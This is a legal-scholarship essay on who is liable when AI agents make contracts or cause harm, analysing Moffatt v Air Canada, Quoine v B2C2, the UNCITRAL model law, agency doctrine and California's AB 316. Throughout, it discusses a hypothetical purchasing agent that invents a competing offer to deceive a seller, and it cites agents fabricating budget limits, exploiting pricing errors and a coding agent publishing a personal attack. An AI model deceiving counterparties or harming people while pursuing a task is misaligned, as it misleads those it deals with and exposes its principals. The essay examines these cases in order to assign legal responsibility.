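In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It linked to a page on the airline's website that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

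The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a promise, though people often cite the case as if it had. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Under an objective test of assent, the airline's care would have been irrelevant, and the tribunal would have had to decide whether a reasonable passenger would take the chatbot's answer as an offer despite the page that contradicted it. The decision is therefore weak authority on contracts made by AI agents, and it does not bind other courts.

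### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that nobody on either side knew about until they had happened. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, so its own software placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that software to match. The software could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new offers, and those on the exchange gradually ran out.

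On 19 April, the exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, offered by a trading firm called B2C2. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed the firm's software to work out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether so that the program would still have a price if there were too few orders.

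The customers paid roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoins per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 could not take advantage of it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew about trades that its staff had not seen.

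Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour followed from choices he had made. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They also considered anything he learned before the trades. A programmer who discovers that customers are making mistakes, and leaves the software running to profit from them, can't defend himself by saying he didn't know when he wrote it.

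B2C2 won on this test. Boonen had included the fallback price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to predict these trades. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, but the majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through software with no chance to review the terms.

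Lord Mance dissented, describing computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He objected that the majority's test leaves out the state of the market at the time of the trade, which normally reveals that a price is a mistake. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have thought that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. He thought the answer was clearly yes, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had given the email little weight because Boonen sent it after the trades. Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo them, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else beyond the loss of the windfall.

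The majority's best argument is that traders need to know whether a completed deal will stand, especially when they have agreed that it is irreversible. But Lord Mance's rule would undo very few deals, because prices are rarely wrong by a factor of 250.

### When no programmer chose the strategy

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had predicted that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose mental state counts when a party makes contracts through a less predictable AI system.

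A buying agent might learn from thousands of purchases that online sellers occasionally misplace a decimal point, and that ordering before they notice saves money. It begins to check their websites every few seconds, and one night it buys a $4,000 pump for $40. Nobody programmed this strategy, and the managers have noticed only that costs are falling. A court that looks for a programmer who meant to exploit sellers' mistakes will not find one. The seller would then have no defence of mistake, even though the software exploits such mistakes systematically.

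The majority knew of a similar danger and quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who warned that a party should not become immune from the law of mistake merely because it uses an algorithm. Looking at the programmer's knowledge mostly prevents this when the programmer chose how the software behaves, but not when the software learned its behaviour.

The majority also referred to the person running the algorithm, so a court could examine what the managers knew instead. If a manager reads the agent's log, sees what it is doing and leaves it running, the company knows. This gives companies a reason not to read logs. The rule that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge would cover a manager who suspected something, but not one who never thought about it.

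Lord Mance's test still works here because it doesn't depend on who chose the strategy. Any reasonable buyer would realise that a price of $40 for a $4,000 pump was a mistake. The test is less useful if the price is $3,000, which could be a genuine discount. But the agent might have much better evidence than an ordinary buyer, for example if it had compared the price with hundreds of earlier ones and labelled it a probable error. In such cases, the court should use the agent's own records, which fits O'Keefe and his co-authors' suggestion that an agent knows the information it receives while running. If the log shows that the agent bought the pump because it had identified the price as a mistake, the company should have to return the pump.

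### The United Nations model law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that deals with trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers systems that learn as well as deterministic ones, but has no force in a country until that country enacts it. In an accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters avoided calling systems "autonomous" or referring to their "decisions" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own.

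Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the particular action, and can't disown it solely because it was unexpected. The purchasing agent's actions would almost certainly be attributed to the buying company, not the developer.

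The drafters considered adding a rule about what a party intends or knows when software acts for it. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. They dropped the idea because national laws vary so much in their requirements about states of mind, and left the problem to judges. They also kept attribution separate from liability. A court could therefore use article 7 to decide whose message the purchasing agent sent, but not whether the message was a lie.

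Article 8, which countries can leave out, protects people from some unexpected actions by their software. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the person responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that this person did not expect it. The workshop could use article 8 to refuse the 400 lathes. But the seller might reply that everybody knows AI agents occasionally make such errors, so the workshop should have expected one. Article 8 will give users of AI agents less protection as the agents' unreliability becomes better known.

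Article 8 would not have settled the dispute in *Quoine* either. The customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but it is less clear that B2C2 should have known this. UNCITRAL bases the test on a reasonable person in the same situation. That could mean a trader who is asleep while the software runs, which would favour the majority's result, or one who is watching the screen, which would favour Lord Mance's.

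Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what happens when software makes a strange deal, since article 8 applies only if they have not agreed otherwise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for contracts made by software in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved their May 2026 draft when they circulated it.

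### Reliance and blame

Courts may not be able to handle fraud in the same way. Even if deploying an agent can supply the intention to buy, it may not supply the intention to deceive, because legal intent has different functions in different fields. Gervais and Nay recognise this, although they treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. In contract law, courts use intent to separate binding promises from talk, while in criminal law they use it to help decide how much blame someone deserves.

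This difference limits what we can conclude from contract law. The Virginia court could disregard Zehmer's private thoughts because it was protecting Lucy, who had read the document, believed it and acted on it. The court did not punish Zehmer, who had to hand over the farm but in return for the $50,000 Lucy had offered. A finding of fraud, by contrast, labels the defendant dishonest and may lead to punitive damages.

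The reasonable observer is also a poor judge of lies. A reasonable seller who read the purchasing agent's message would have believed that a competitor had offered the equipment for $80,000, which is what a good liar would want the seller to believe. An objective reading can establish that the buying company claimed to have another offer, but not that anyone knew the claim was false. For a physical injury, the observer may have nothing to interpret, since a warehouse robot that hits a worker has not communicated anything.

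Deploying an agent does not by itself prove an intention to deceive. A company that sets an agent to work buying equipment has decided to accept purchases it hasn't seen, but it hasn't decided to deceive sellers. If deployment were enough, a company that had trained its agent to be honest would be as guilty of fraud as one that had trained it to lie. A legislature might still want both companies to pay for the seller's loss, but it should call that strict liability.

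Even contract law becomes less objective when one party may have taken unfair advantage of another. It would have mattered whether Lucy heard the whisper, and in *Quoine* the majority examined Boonen's motives closely. The rules for such cases are the part of contract law that most resembles the law of wrongs, and judges disagree about how to apply them to software.

### The purchasing agent's bargain

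A company that tells its AI agent to buy equipment at the lowest price is bound if the agent agrees to pay $80,000. If the company finds the same equipment for $70,000 the next day, it can't withdraw on the ground that no manager saw the agreement. The seller is bound too, unless it has a reason to undo the sale.

Mistake is unlikely to release the seller from the contract. The seller knew what it was selling and for how much, and was wrong only about whether it had a competitor. In *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The judges held that this belief alone would not release him, even if the farmer selling them had noticed it and kept quiet. Likewise, if the purchasing agent had merely noticed that the seller was worried about competitors and said nothing, the sale would stand.

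But the agent made a false statement, so the seller can claim misrepresentation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can undo a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. Because a material misrepresentation is enough, the seller doesn't have to prove that anybody knew the statement was false. It has to show that the statement was likely to persuade a reasonable seller to agree, and the claim of a competing offer $15,000 below the asking price clearly was.

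The company may argue that the message wasn't its own statement, but this argument is weak because the company relies on the agent's other emails from the same negotiation to hold the seller to the lower price. Its better argument is that experienced sellers expect buyers to bluff, so this seller was not justified in believing the message. That argument is harder to maintain if the seller asked who had made the offer and the agent gave a name.

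If the seller had used an AI agent too, the price might have fallen before any human read the false message. A court could still find that the message induced the sale if the seller's agent would have kept the price at $95,000 without it. The seller could show this by rerunning the negotiation without the message, enough times to rule out chance.

Undoing the sale might not fully compensate the seller. The seller would return the $80,000 and take back the equipment, which is a good result if another customer will pay $95,000. But if the company has used the equipment for six months, the seller would get back a used machine, perhaps with some payment for the wear. The seller could also lose the right to undo the sale by waiting too long after discovering the lie. If it preferred to let the company keep the equipment and recover the $15,000, it would normally have to sue for a wrong such as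 deceit, and again prove that somebody knew the offer did not exist.

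## Charging an agent's ascribed intention to the organisation that uses it

The seller can't sue software, so to recover $15,000 for deceit it needs another defendant. Even if a court treats the purchasing agent's message as a knowing lie, the court still needs a reason to hold the buying company liable for it. When a human employee lies, courts find that reason in four routine steps.

### From a clerk's lie to the employer's money

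Suppose a human buyer named Dana invented the $80,000 offer. She has committed a wrong, deceit. She is also the company's employee, a relation that can make the company liable for what she does. She lied while bargaining over a purchase the company had assigned to her, so the lie fell within the scope of her job. The company therefore owes the seller $15,000, even if it trained her well and told her never to lie. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

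Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI agent's scope of employment could come from its system prompt, the standing instructions its deployer writes. A very broad instruction, such as "get the lowest price", would then bring a wide range of conduct within that scope. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If Dana had lied to the seller purely out of spite, the company might not have to pay. So the third step can also depend on intention, and a court would need some functional account of what the agent was trying to do. Here that account is simple, because the lie was a means of lowering the price for the company.

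Apparent authority, which can bind a company to purchases its agent makes, is another basis for liability. A company is generally liable when someone with apparent authority deceives outsiders in its name, even if that person is an outside broker. The purchasing agent had apparent authority to bargain, so the rule would cover its message. Apparent authority makes the second and third steps easier to prove, but there must still be a wrong.

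### No tort to pass on

O'Keefe's point about legal duties matters here because a tort is a breach of a legal duty. The agent has no legal duties, so it has committed no tort for which the company could be vicariously liable. Gervais and Nay say that principals are generally bound by misrepresentations within an agent's authority. They apply this rule to the bluffs in their negotiation experiment, but it developed for agents who had duties of their own.

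The difficulty is that an AI agent has no legal duty to breach. The fact that nobody can sue it is not an obstacle. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer over his careless driving, although at the time she couldn't sue her husband. His driving was still unlawful, and the employer could not rely on his immunity.

A legislature could close the gap by taking O'Keefe's actual approach and placing duties on AI agents. A court could instead extend the as-if-human test to *respondeat superior*. For a single lawsuit, extending the test seems the smaller change, since the court wouldn't have to decide what other duties an AI agent has.

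A third repair treats the message as the company's own. Gervais and Nay point to *Anderson v. TikTok*, where a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's selection of content as the platform's "own expressive conduct". If the buying company is the speaker, the court doesn't need to find that the agent committed a tort, but it must still decide what the company knew. The seller might not have to prove actual knowledge under the Massachusetts rule that failing to make an easy check is reckless, because the company could have searched its own files for the offer in minutes.

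In criminal law, a person who deliberately uses a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty as if he had acted alone. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI as the "quintessential" innocent agent. The innocent agent doctrine would cover a manager who set up the agent to cheat sellers, but it does not apply in this case because no manager wanted the lie told.

The cleanest fix would be a statute making deployers directly liable when their agents cause a loss by doing something that would have been a tort if an employee had done it. The Rhode Island bills were similar but applied to developers.

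### How a company comes to know things

If the message counts as the company's own, the court needs a way to attribute knowledge or intention to a company, which has no mind either. Traditionally, courts charge an employee's knowledge or intention to the company. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers. An assistant traffic manager had taken part in the scheme, and the Court charged his knowledge and purposes to the railway. He had acted within his authority, and the railway stood to gain from the business. Mukherjee and Chang note that later courts have looked for an employee who meant, at least partly, to benefit the company, whether or not it profited.

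*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further by combining what several employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques together, each for a smaller sum. The court allowed the jury to combine one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals with another's knowledge of the reporting rule. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing something by dividing the information among departments.

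Courts have been much more reluctant to combine the states of mind of innocent employees into an intention to deceive than to combine what employees know. If one employee knows there is no rival offer and another, unaware of this, tells the seller there is one, the company has all the facts, but neither employee has tried to deceive anyone.

Nobody on the purchasing company's staff knew about the agent's message, so combining what they knew would not establish even knowledge. The court could add the agent's log to what the staff knew, and O'Keefe and his co-authors' comparison with a company's records gives it some reason to. But this is a bigger step than the one in *Bank of New England*, where human beings knew each of the facts. In a paper excerpted in The Living Library's *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability if the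 law keeps defining their misconduct through their employees' misconduct. The purchasing company is an example, because it used software to replace Dana, the person whose intention a court would have attributed to it.

Bant (2024) argues in *'Systems Intentionality'* that companies manifest their states of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices they actually operate. A written code of ethics counts for little if the company's real way of working contradicts it. On this approach, a court doesn't have to find one guilty employee, and it can treat an AI agent as part of the company's way of buying equipment.

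Suppose the company uses its agent for 400 purchases. The agent claims to have a rival offer in 120 of them, but a real offer exists in only 30 of those cases. Managers receive a monthly report showing that these claims bring the largest discounts, and they change nothing. A court using Bant's model could reasonably find that the company intends to deceive sellers, because deceiving sellers is how it gets discounts. The court could reach this finding even if each manager had read only part of the report.

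The model is weaker for the first lie, because one false message from a newly installed agent reveals little about how the company does business. Bant's chapter *Corporate Evil* (2024) proposes that omissions and gaps built into a system may be understood as choices. On that view, a court might treat the company's failure to tell its agent to be truthful as a choice. But the idea needs a limit, or every careless omission becomes an intention. Managers chose the gap if they discussed a $2 check on claims about competitors and rejected it because bluffing was profitable. If the check never occurred to anyone, they were careless, and calling the omission a choice hides the difference between negligence and fraud.

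### Which of four parties is the principal?

The buying company has been the obvious principal so far, but as many as four parties may be involved. One firm trains the model, another adapts it for purchasing, a third deploys it, and a user types the instruction. Control alone doesn't make someone a principal, because the agent must also be acting on their behalf. The firms that trained and adapted the model have a great deal of influence over how the agent behaves, but it wasn't bargaining for either of them. If the user was an employee doing her job, she was acting for the company too, so the principal is the company that deployed the agent.

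The answer is less clear when the user is a customer of the deployer. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos that he couldn't afford. He had chosen the goal but not how the agent pursued it, and Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's torts, so Yao would look first to the developer or deployer that let the agent commit users to large payments without asking them.

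This is a sensible way to protect consumers, but it shouldn't protect the buying company, which is itself the deployer and could have restricted what the agent claimed. The contractor comparison also works badly for lies, because a firm whose outside broker deceives a customer in its name can be liable through apparent authority, even though it never controlled how the broker worked.

A company that supplies software can be an agent too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Mukherjee and Chang discuss, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring tools disproportionately reject people because of race, age or disability. In July 2024, the judge let some claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its tools, since the employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. If a service firm ran the purchasing agent for the buying company, a court could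 similarly treat the firm as the company's agent. That would add a legal person with duties to the chain, but there would still be no person who had lied, because the firm's staff hadn't seen the message either. The surviving claims in *Mobley* concerned discriminatory effects and didn't require an intention to discriminate.

Sometimes nobody can identify an agent's principal. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan divides deployments into those where one firm builds and runs the agent, those where the developer and deployer are separate but known, and those where nobody can identify either. Agency law, negligence, strict liability and two other doctrines all fail in the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, including registration and proof of ability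 to pay. Ascribing an intention to an anonymous agent would not help the seller without rules like these.

### A map of who contributed what

When several known parties contributed to a harm, Mukherjee and Chang propose that the court draw a graph. Its nodes are people, organisations and AI agents, and its edges are the causal links between them. Each edge has a direction, a label describing what happened, and a weight such as heavy, moderate or light. The weight comes from their three proxies for intent, foresight and care. The AI agents appear on the graph but can't owe anything, so the court follows the edges back to people and organisations.

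One of their examples is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. SafeRent sold landlords a score for screening tenants. Applicants alleged that the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic people because it relied too heavily on credit history and ignored the guaranteed income from housing vouchers. On the graph, an edge from SafeRent to its software represents the design of the score, and an edge from the landlord to the software represents the decision to select and use it. The second edge gets heavier if the landlord had reason to know about the discriminatory effect. The judge refused to dismiss the claims against the landlord, holding that landlords couldn't "outsource" their fair-housing obligations to a vendor. SafeRent later settled and agreed not to score voucher holders for five years, with some exceptions.

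The graph keeps a landlord or vendor from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software, but its weights are less exact than they look. Mukherjee and Chang compare them to the balancing that judges already do. They give no rule for turning "heavy" and "moderate" into shares of the damages, so two juries could draw the same graph and divide the damages quite differently.

The graph measures fault, which is a more important limit for the seller. Mukherjee and Chang say their method is not strict liability and finds nobody at fault for a truly unforeseeable act by a well-designed system. *Respondeat superior* helps victims because it doesn't require the employer to be at fault. If the graph replaced it, a careful company would pay for Dana's lie but not for the same lie by software. The graph is better suited to dividing the cost after the seller has been paid. If the company pays $15,000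 and a jury finds the developer 30 per cent responsible, the company could recover $4,500 from the developer where the law allows a claim for contribution.

### When an agent wanders off

Even when it is clear who the principal is, the principal isn't liable for everything the agent does. Courts distinguish a *detour*, such as a delivery driver stopping for coffee, from a *frolic*, such as the driver taking the van to the beach for the day. The employer remains liable during a detour but usually not during a frolic. Yao applies this distinction to AI agents that drift from their tasks, and calls serious drift a "computational frolic". Under this approach, a computational frolic ends the user's liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective product, because the developer built a system that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

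To tell drift from an unauthorised way of doing the job, Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting a third party, without getting confirmation?

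A step is a frolic if it pursues some new goal, but not if it is connected to the user's goal, even when the step is harmful and the user would never have approved it. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked permission, but doesn't by itself make the step a frolic.

Yao's clearest example of a frolic is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging self-harm without the user asking. In a mixed example from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after its code was rejected. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and reportedly hadn't read the post. Blogging was part of the job, but Yao thinks writing the attack moved towards drift.

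Judged by these questions, the purchasing agent's lie is not a frolic, because the company set the goal, the lie was a means of achieving it, and the agent had permission to send emails. This seems right, and it matches the treatment of Dana, who would still have been doing her job, though badly.

The comparison is less convincing for real drift, however. An employee on a frolic is pursuing his own interests, which is part of why it seems unfair to charge his employer. Software that drifts usually has no interests of its own. It drifts because of its design and where it is used, and the deployer chose to take that risk. Moving liability to the developer also helps only some victims. Product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, so a person who lost money to a drifting agent's lie might lose the claim against the deployer without gaining one against the developer.

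### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases from using an AI agent's independence as an excuse. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI alleged to have caused harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, says there were no examples of a defendant winning with this defence, and that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that the bill doesn't make anything easier to prove.

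The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted version addresses this concern by preserving evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can't argue that its agent invented the rival offer autonomously, but it can still make the nearly identical argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent doing so.

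If the seller sued in California, AB 316 would bar the company from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted alone. The company could still argue that nobody knew the statement was false, because that denies an element of fraud and doesn't rely on the agent's autonomy. It could also make O'Keefe's point that the agent committed no tort. The seller would still have to prove a lie, which AB 316 does not establish.

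The statute may cause more trouble for Yao's frolic rule. A deployer that says its agent abandoned the assigned task comes close to saying that the agent caused the harm autonomously. Its lawyers would reply that the claimant must prove the agent was acting within its task, and that they are only disputing that point. A California court will have to decide which description is correct.

### Biting dogs and lying software

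The law has long held people liable for harm done by animals, which choose their own actions but cannot be sued. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage. Someone who keeps a dog is liable without proof of carelessness if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was abnormally dangerous, for example because it had bitten people before. The court does not have to decide what the animal intended in either case. Gervais and Nay take this as support for their view that the law can deal with behaviour without settling questions about minds.

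The dog rule would give the seller less to prove. If the agent had already invented offers in two earlier negotiations, and another seller had complained, the company would be like the owner of a dog that has bitten twice. The seller would have to prove only that the company knew the agent tended to invent offers, not that anyone knew about this particular lie.

The analogy is harder to apply when a court has to decide what counts as abnormal. A dog's owner is strictly liable for a tendency that is unusual in dogs. If most purchasing agents bluff, bluffing isn't unusual, and the company could defend itself by showing that its competitors' agents bluff too. The seller would answer that such agents are more like tigers, since the whole species is known to be dangerous. But strict liability for animals mainly covers physical injury, and an invented offer doesn't physically injure anyone.

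Animals also differ from AI agents in ways that matter here. Gervais and Nay observe that nobody engineers an animal's objectives, whereas an AI agent's conduct can be traced to design choices. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, add that AI systems reason in a sophisticated way that animals don't. For a claim about a lie, I would give more weight to the fact that a dog doesn't speak for its owner, whereas the purchasing agent wrote in the company's name and the company kept the discount.

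Roman law's treatment of slaves is a closer comparison, because slaves were human beings who could bargain but whom the law denied personhood. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master was fully liable for a contract he had ordered. If the slave was managing a fund on the master's behalf, the master's liability for those dealings was limited to the value of the fund. A similar cap might suit an AI agent with a fixed budget, but the Roman rules they describe concerned contracts, and a cap on liability for lies would leave some victims without full compensation.

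### The company should pay

The incriminating log described earlier would prove a knowing lie if Dana had left the same trail. On that evidence, a court should ascribe the same knowledge and purpose to the agent, but only to compensate the seller. The company was the principal because it put the agent to work, let it write in the company's name and took the benefit. The lie was within the scope of the task because it was a way of getting the lowest price. The company therefore owes the seller $15,000.

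The company's best defence is that software can't commit a tort, so the company has no tort to answer for. A cautious judge might accept this and leave it to the legislature to change the law. But a company could then keep the proceeds of a lie by using software in place of the person who would have told it. Ordering an innocent company to pay $15,000 is also less harsh than it sounds, because that is exactly what the company gained. The case would be harder if the seller had closed a factory because of the lie and lost $2 million.

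The seller shouldn't get punitive damages on these facts. Many American courts award them against an employer only if a manager took part in the wrong, approved it, or was reckless in employing the person who committed it. No manager knew about this message. If managers had seen the monthly report on 400 purchases and left the agent running, the company would have a guilty state of mind of its own, and punitive damages would be easier to justify.

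If the log instead shows that the agent misread an old quotation, the fraud claim probably fails, and the seller would have to settle for undoing the sale.

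## What an agent's conduct proves about its developer's own fault

The seller may also want to sue the developer, perhaps because the buying company has gone out of business. The agent was bargaining for the company, so the developer is not vicariously liable for what the agent wrote. The seller would have to prove that the developer is directly liable, meaning liable for its own fault, such as careless testing or a reckless release.

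Direct liability doesn't require the machine to have intended anything. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot because its maker never tested the sensors, it doesn't matter whether the robot was aiming at the foot. Asking how the machine behaved can even distract a court from the developer's fault. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model repeats a wrong answer from a database that its developer connected to it, and the user is poisoned. The developer may have been careless in supplying the database even if the model behaved reasonably in relying on it.

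In cases of physical injury, an agent's conduct matters mainly as evidence of what its developer did wrong. Ascribing an intention to the agent makes a difference only when the loss is financial or emotional.

### Four ways to blame a developer

The most general claim is negligence. The seller would ask whether the developer tested its model in negotiations, whether it rewarded the model for getting low prices without penalising lies, and whether it warned customers that the model might bluff. But a developer is liable for negligence only if it owed the victim a duty of care, and courts seldom recognise one for purely financial loss.

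Product liability concerns what the developer sold. Under one common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Another test depends on what consumers expect, which is little help to a seller whom an agent has bluffed into a $15,000 discount. The consumer is the company that bought the agent, and the agent may have done exactly what that company hoped. Ramakrishnan also finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product at all.

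A release is reckless if the developer knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. Gervais and Nay like this approach because it examines a decision that people actually made. Recklessness can justify punitive damages, but it does not make the seller's claim a fraud claim, because the developer said nothing to the seller.

The fourth route is wilful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that cancels a test for deception because the first results look bad could meet this standard. A developer that never thought of the test, or skipped it to save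 money, probably does not.

### Does published research end the excuse of ignorance?

Gervais and Nay argue that research on agents' behaviour makes it harder for developers and deployers to plead ignorance. In their negotiation experiment, agents made up budget limits. A company that knows about these results and still sends an agent to negotiate can't easily describe the agent's false claim as a freak accident. Gervais and Nay expect courts to ask more often whether releasing an agent into a high-risk field was reckless, and perhaps to reserve negligence for risks that nobody has documented yet.

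This argument works best for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable developer should have known. A developer that sells a model to handle purchasing ought to read the research on how such models bargain. But recklessness depends on what the developer actually knew, and a published paper doesn't prove that anyone there read it. An internal test report or an engineer's worried email would be much better evidence.

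How often an agent bluffs also matters. A developer may know that agents sometimes bluff without knowing whether its own agent does so in one negotiation out of 20 or one out of 20,000, and only the first looks like a substantial risk. Gervais and Nay gave no rate for bluffing.

A developer can also know that a type of conduct is possible without knowing about a particular act. Recklessness doesn't require knowledge of the particular act. A builder who throws planks onto a path he knows people use is reckless even if he has no idea who will walk past. But to find that the developer knew about the lie to this seller, a court would need evidence about this message, which no general experiment can provide.

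If evidence of deception helps plaintiffs, developers have a reason not to look for it or publish what they find. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious problem with tort liability in general, because society relies on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models. Gervais and Nay suggest that failure to run available stress tests in high-risk settings may support an inference that the developer was aware of the risk. After *Global-Tech*, that inference goes too far unless the developer already suspected what the tests would show. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm. This seems the better solution because it penalises the failure to look without assuming that the developer knew of the risk.

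### A new route to a familiar harm

A developer might admit that it knew about bluffing in general but say that nobody could have predicted an invented $80,000 offer from a competitor. Negligence law has long dealt with this kind of argument. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. It fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child.

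There are limits to liability. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid and, a minute or two later, caused an eruption through a chemical reaction that nobody knew about. The eruption burned a factory worker, but his employer was not liable. A splash was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal regarded the eruption as a different kind of accident.

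The invented offer is closer to *Hughes*, because making up a competitor's price and making up one's own budget are both lies about bargaining position, told to get a better deal. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* would support the same approach, since it argues that developers should not be excused just because an agent caused an injury in a novel way. If the agent had hacked the seller's computers and changed the price list, the developer could argue more plausibly that research on bluffing had given it no warning.

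OpenAI is making a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Ignorance of the plan is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI should have warned the victims, but a weaker answer to a claim that ChatGPT should have had better safeguards. Designers choose safeguards before they know who will misuse a product, so the second claim depends more on whether this type of misuse was foreseeable.

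### Five hundred victims nobody can name

A large developer may be able to predict the number of its victims quite accurately. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses somebody of a crime in one answer out of 100,000, and gives 50 million answers a year. The expected number of false accusations is

50,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 500.

If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without one is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the 500 accusations fall at random on different people among 250 million adults, the chance that the chatbot accuses any particular adult is only one in 500,000.

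Under the substantial-certainty rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whether the developer intends these accusations depends on what counts as the act. An accusation is very unlikely in any one answer, but accusations are certain if the act is releasing the chatbot for a year, and on a literal reading the developer then intends all 500.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts rejects that reading. A comment to section 1, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, says that courts should limit the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. A railway company can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer can be sure that some of its customers will cut themselves, but neither intends the injuries. The comment does not bind courts, and it doesn't define a "small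 class".

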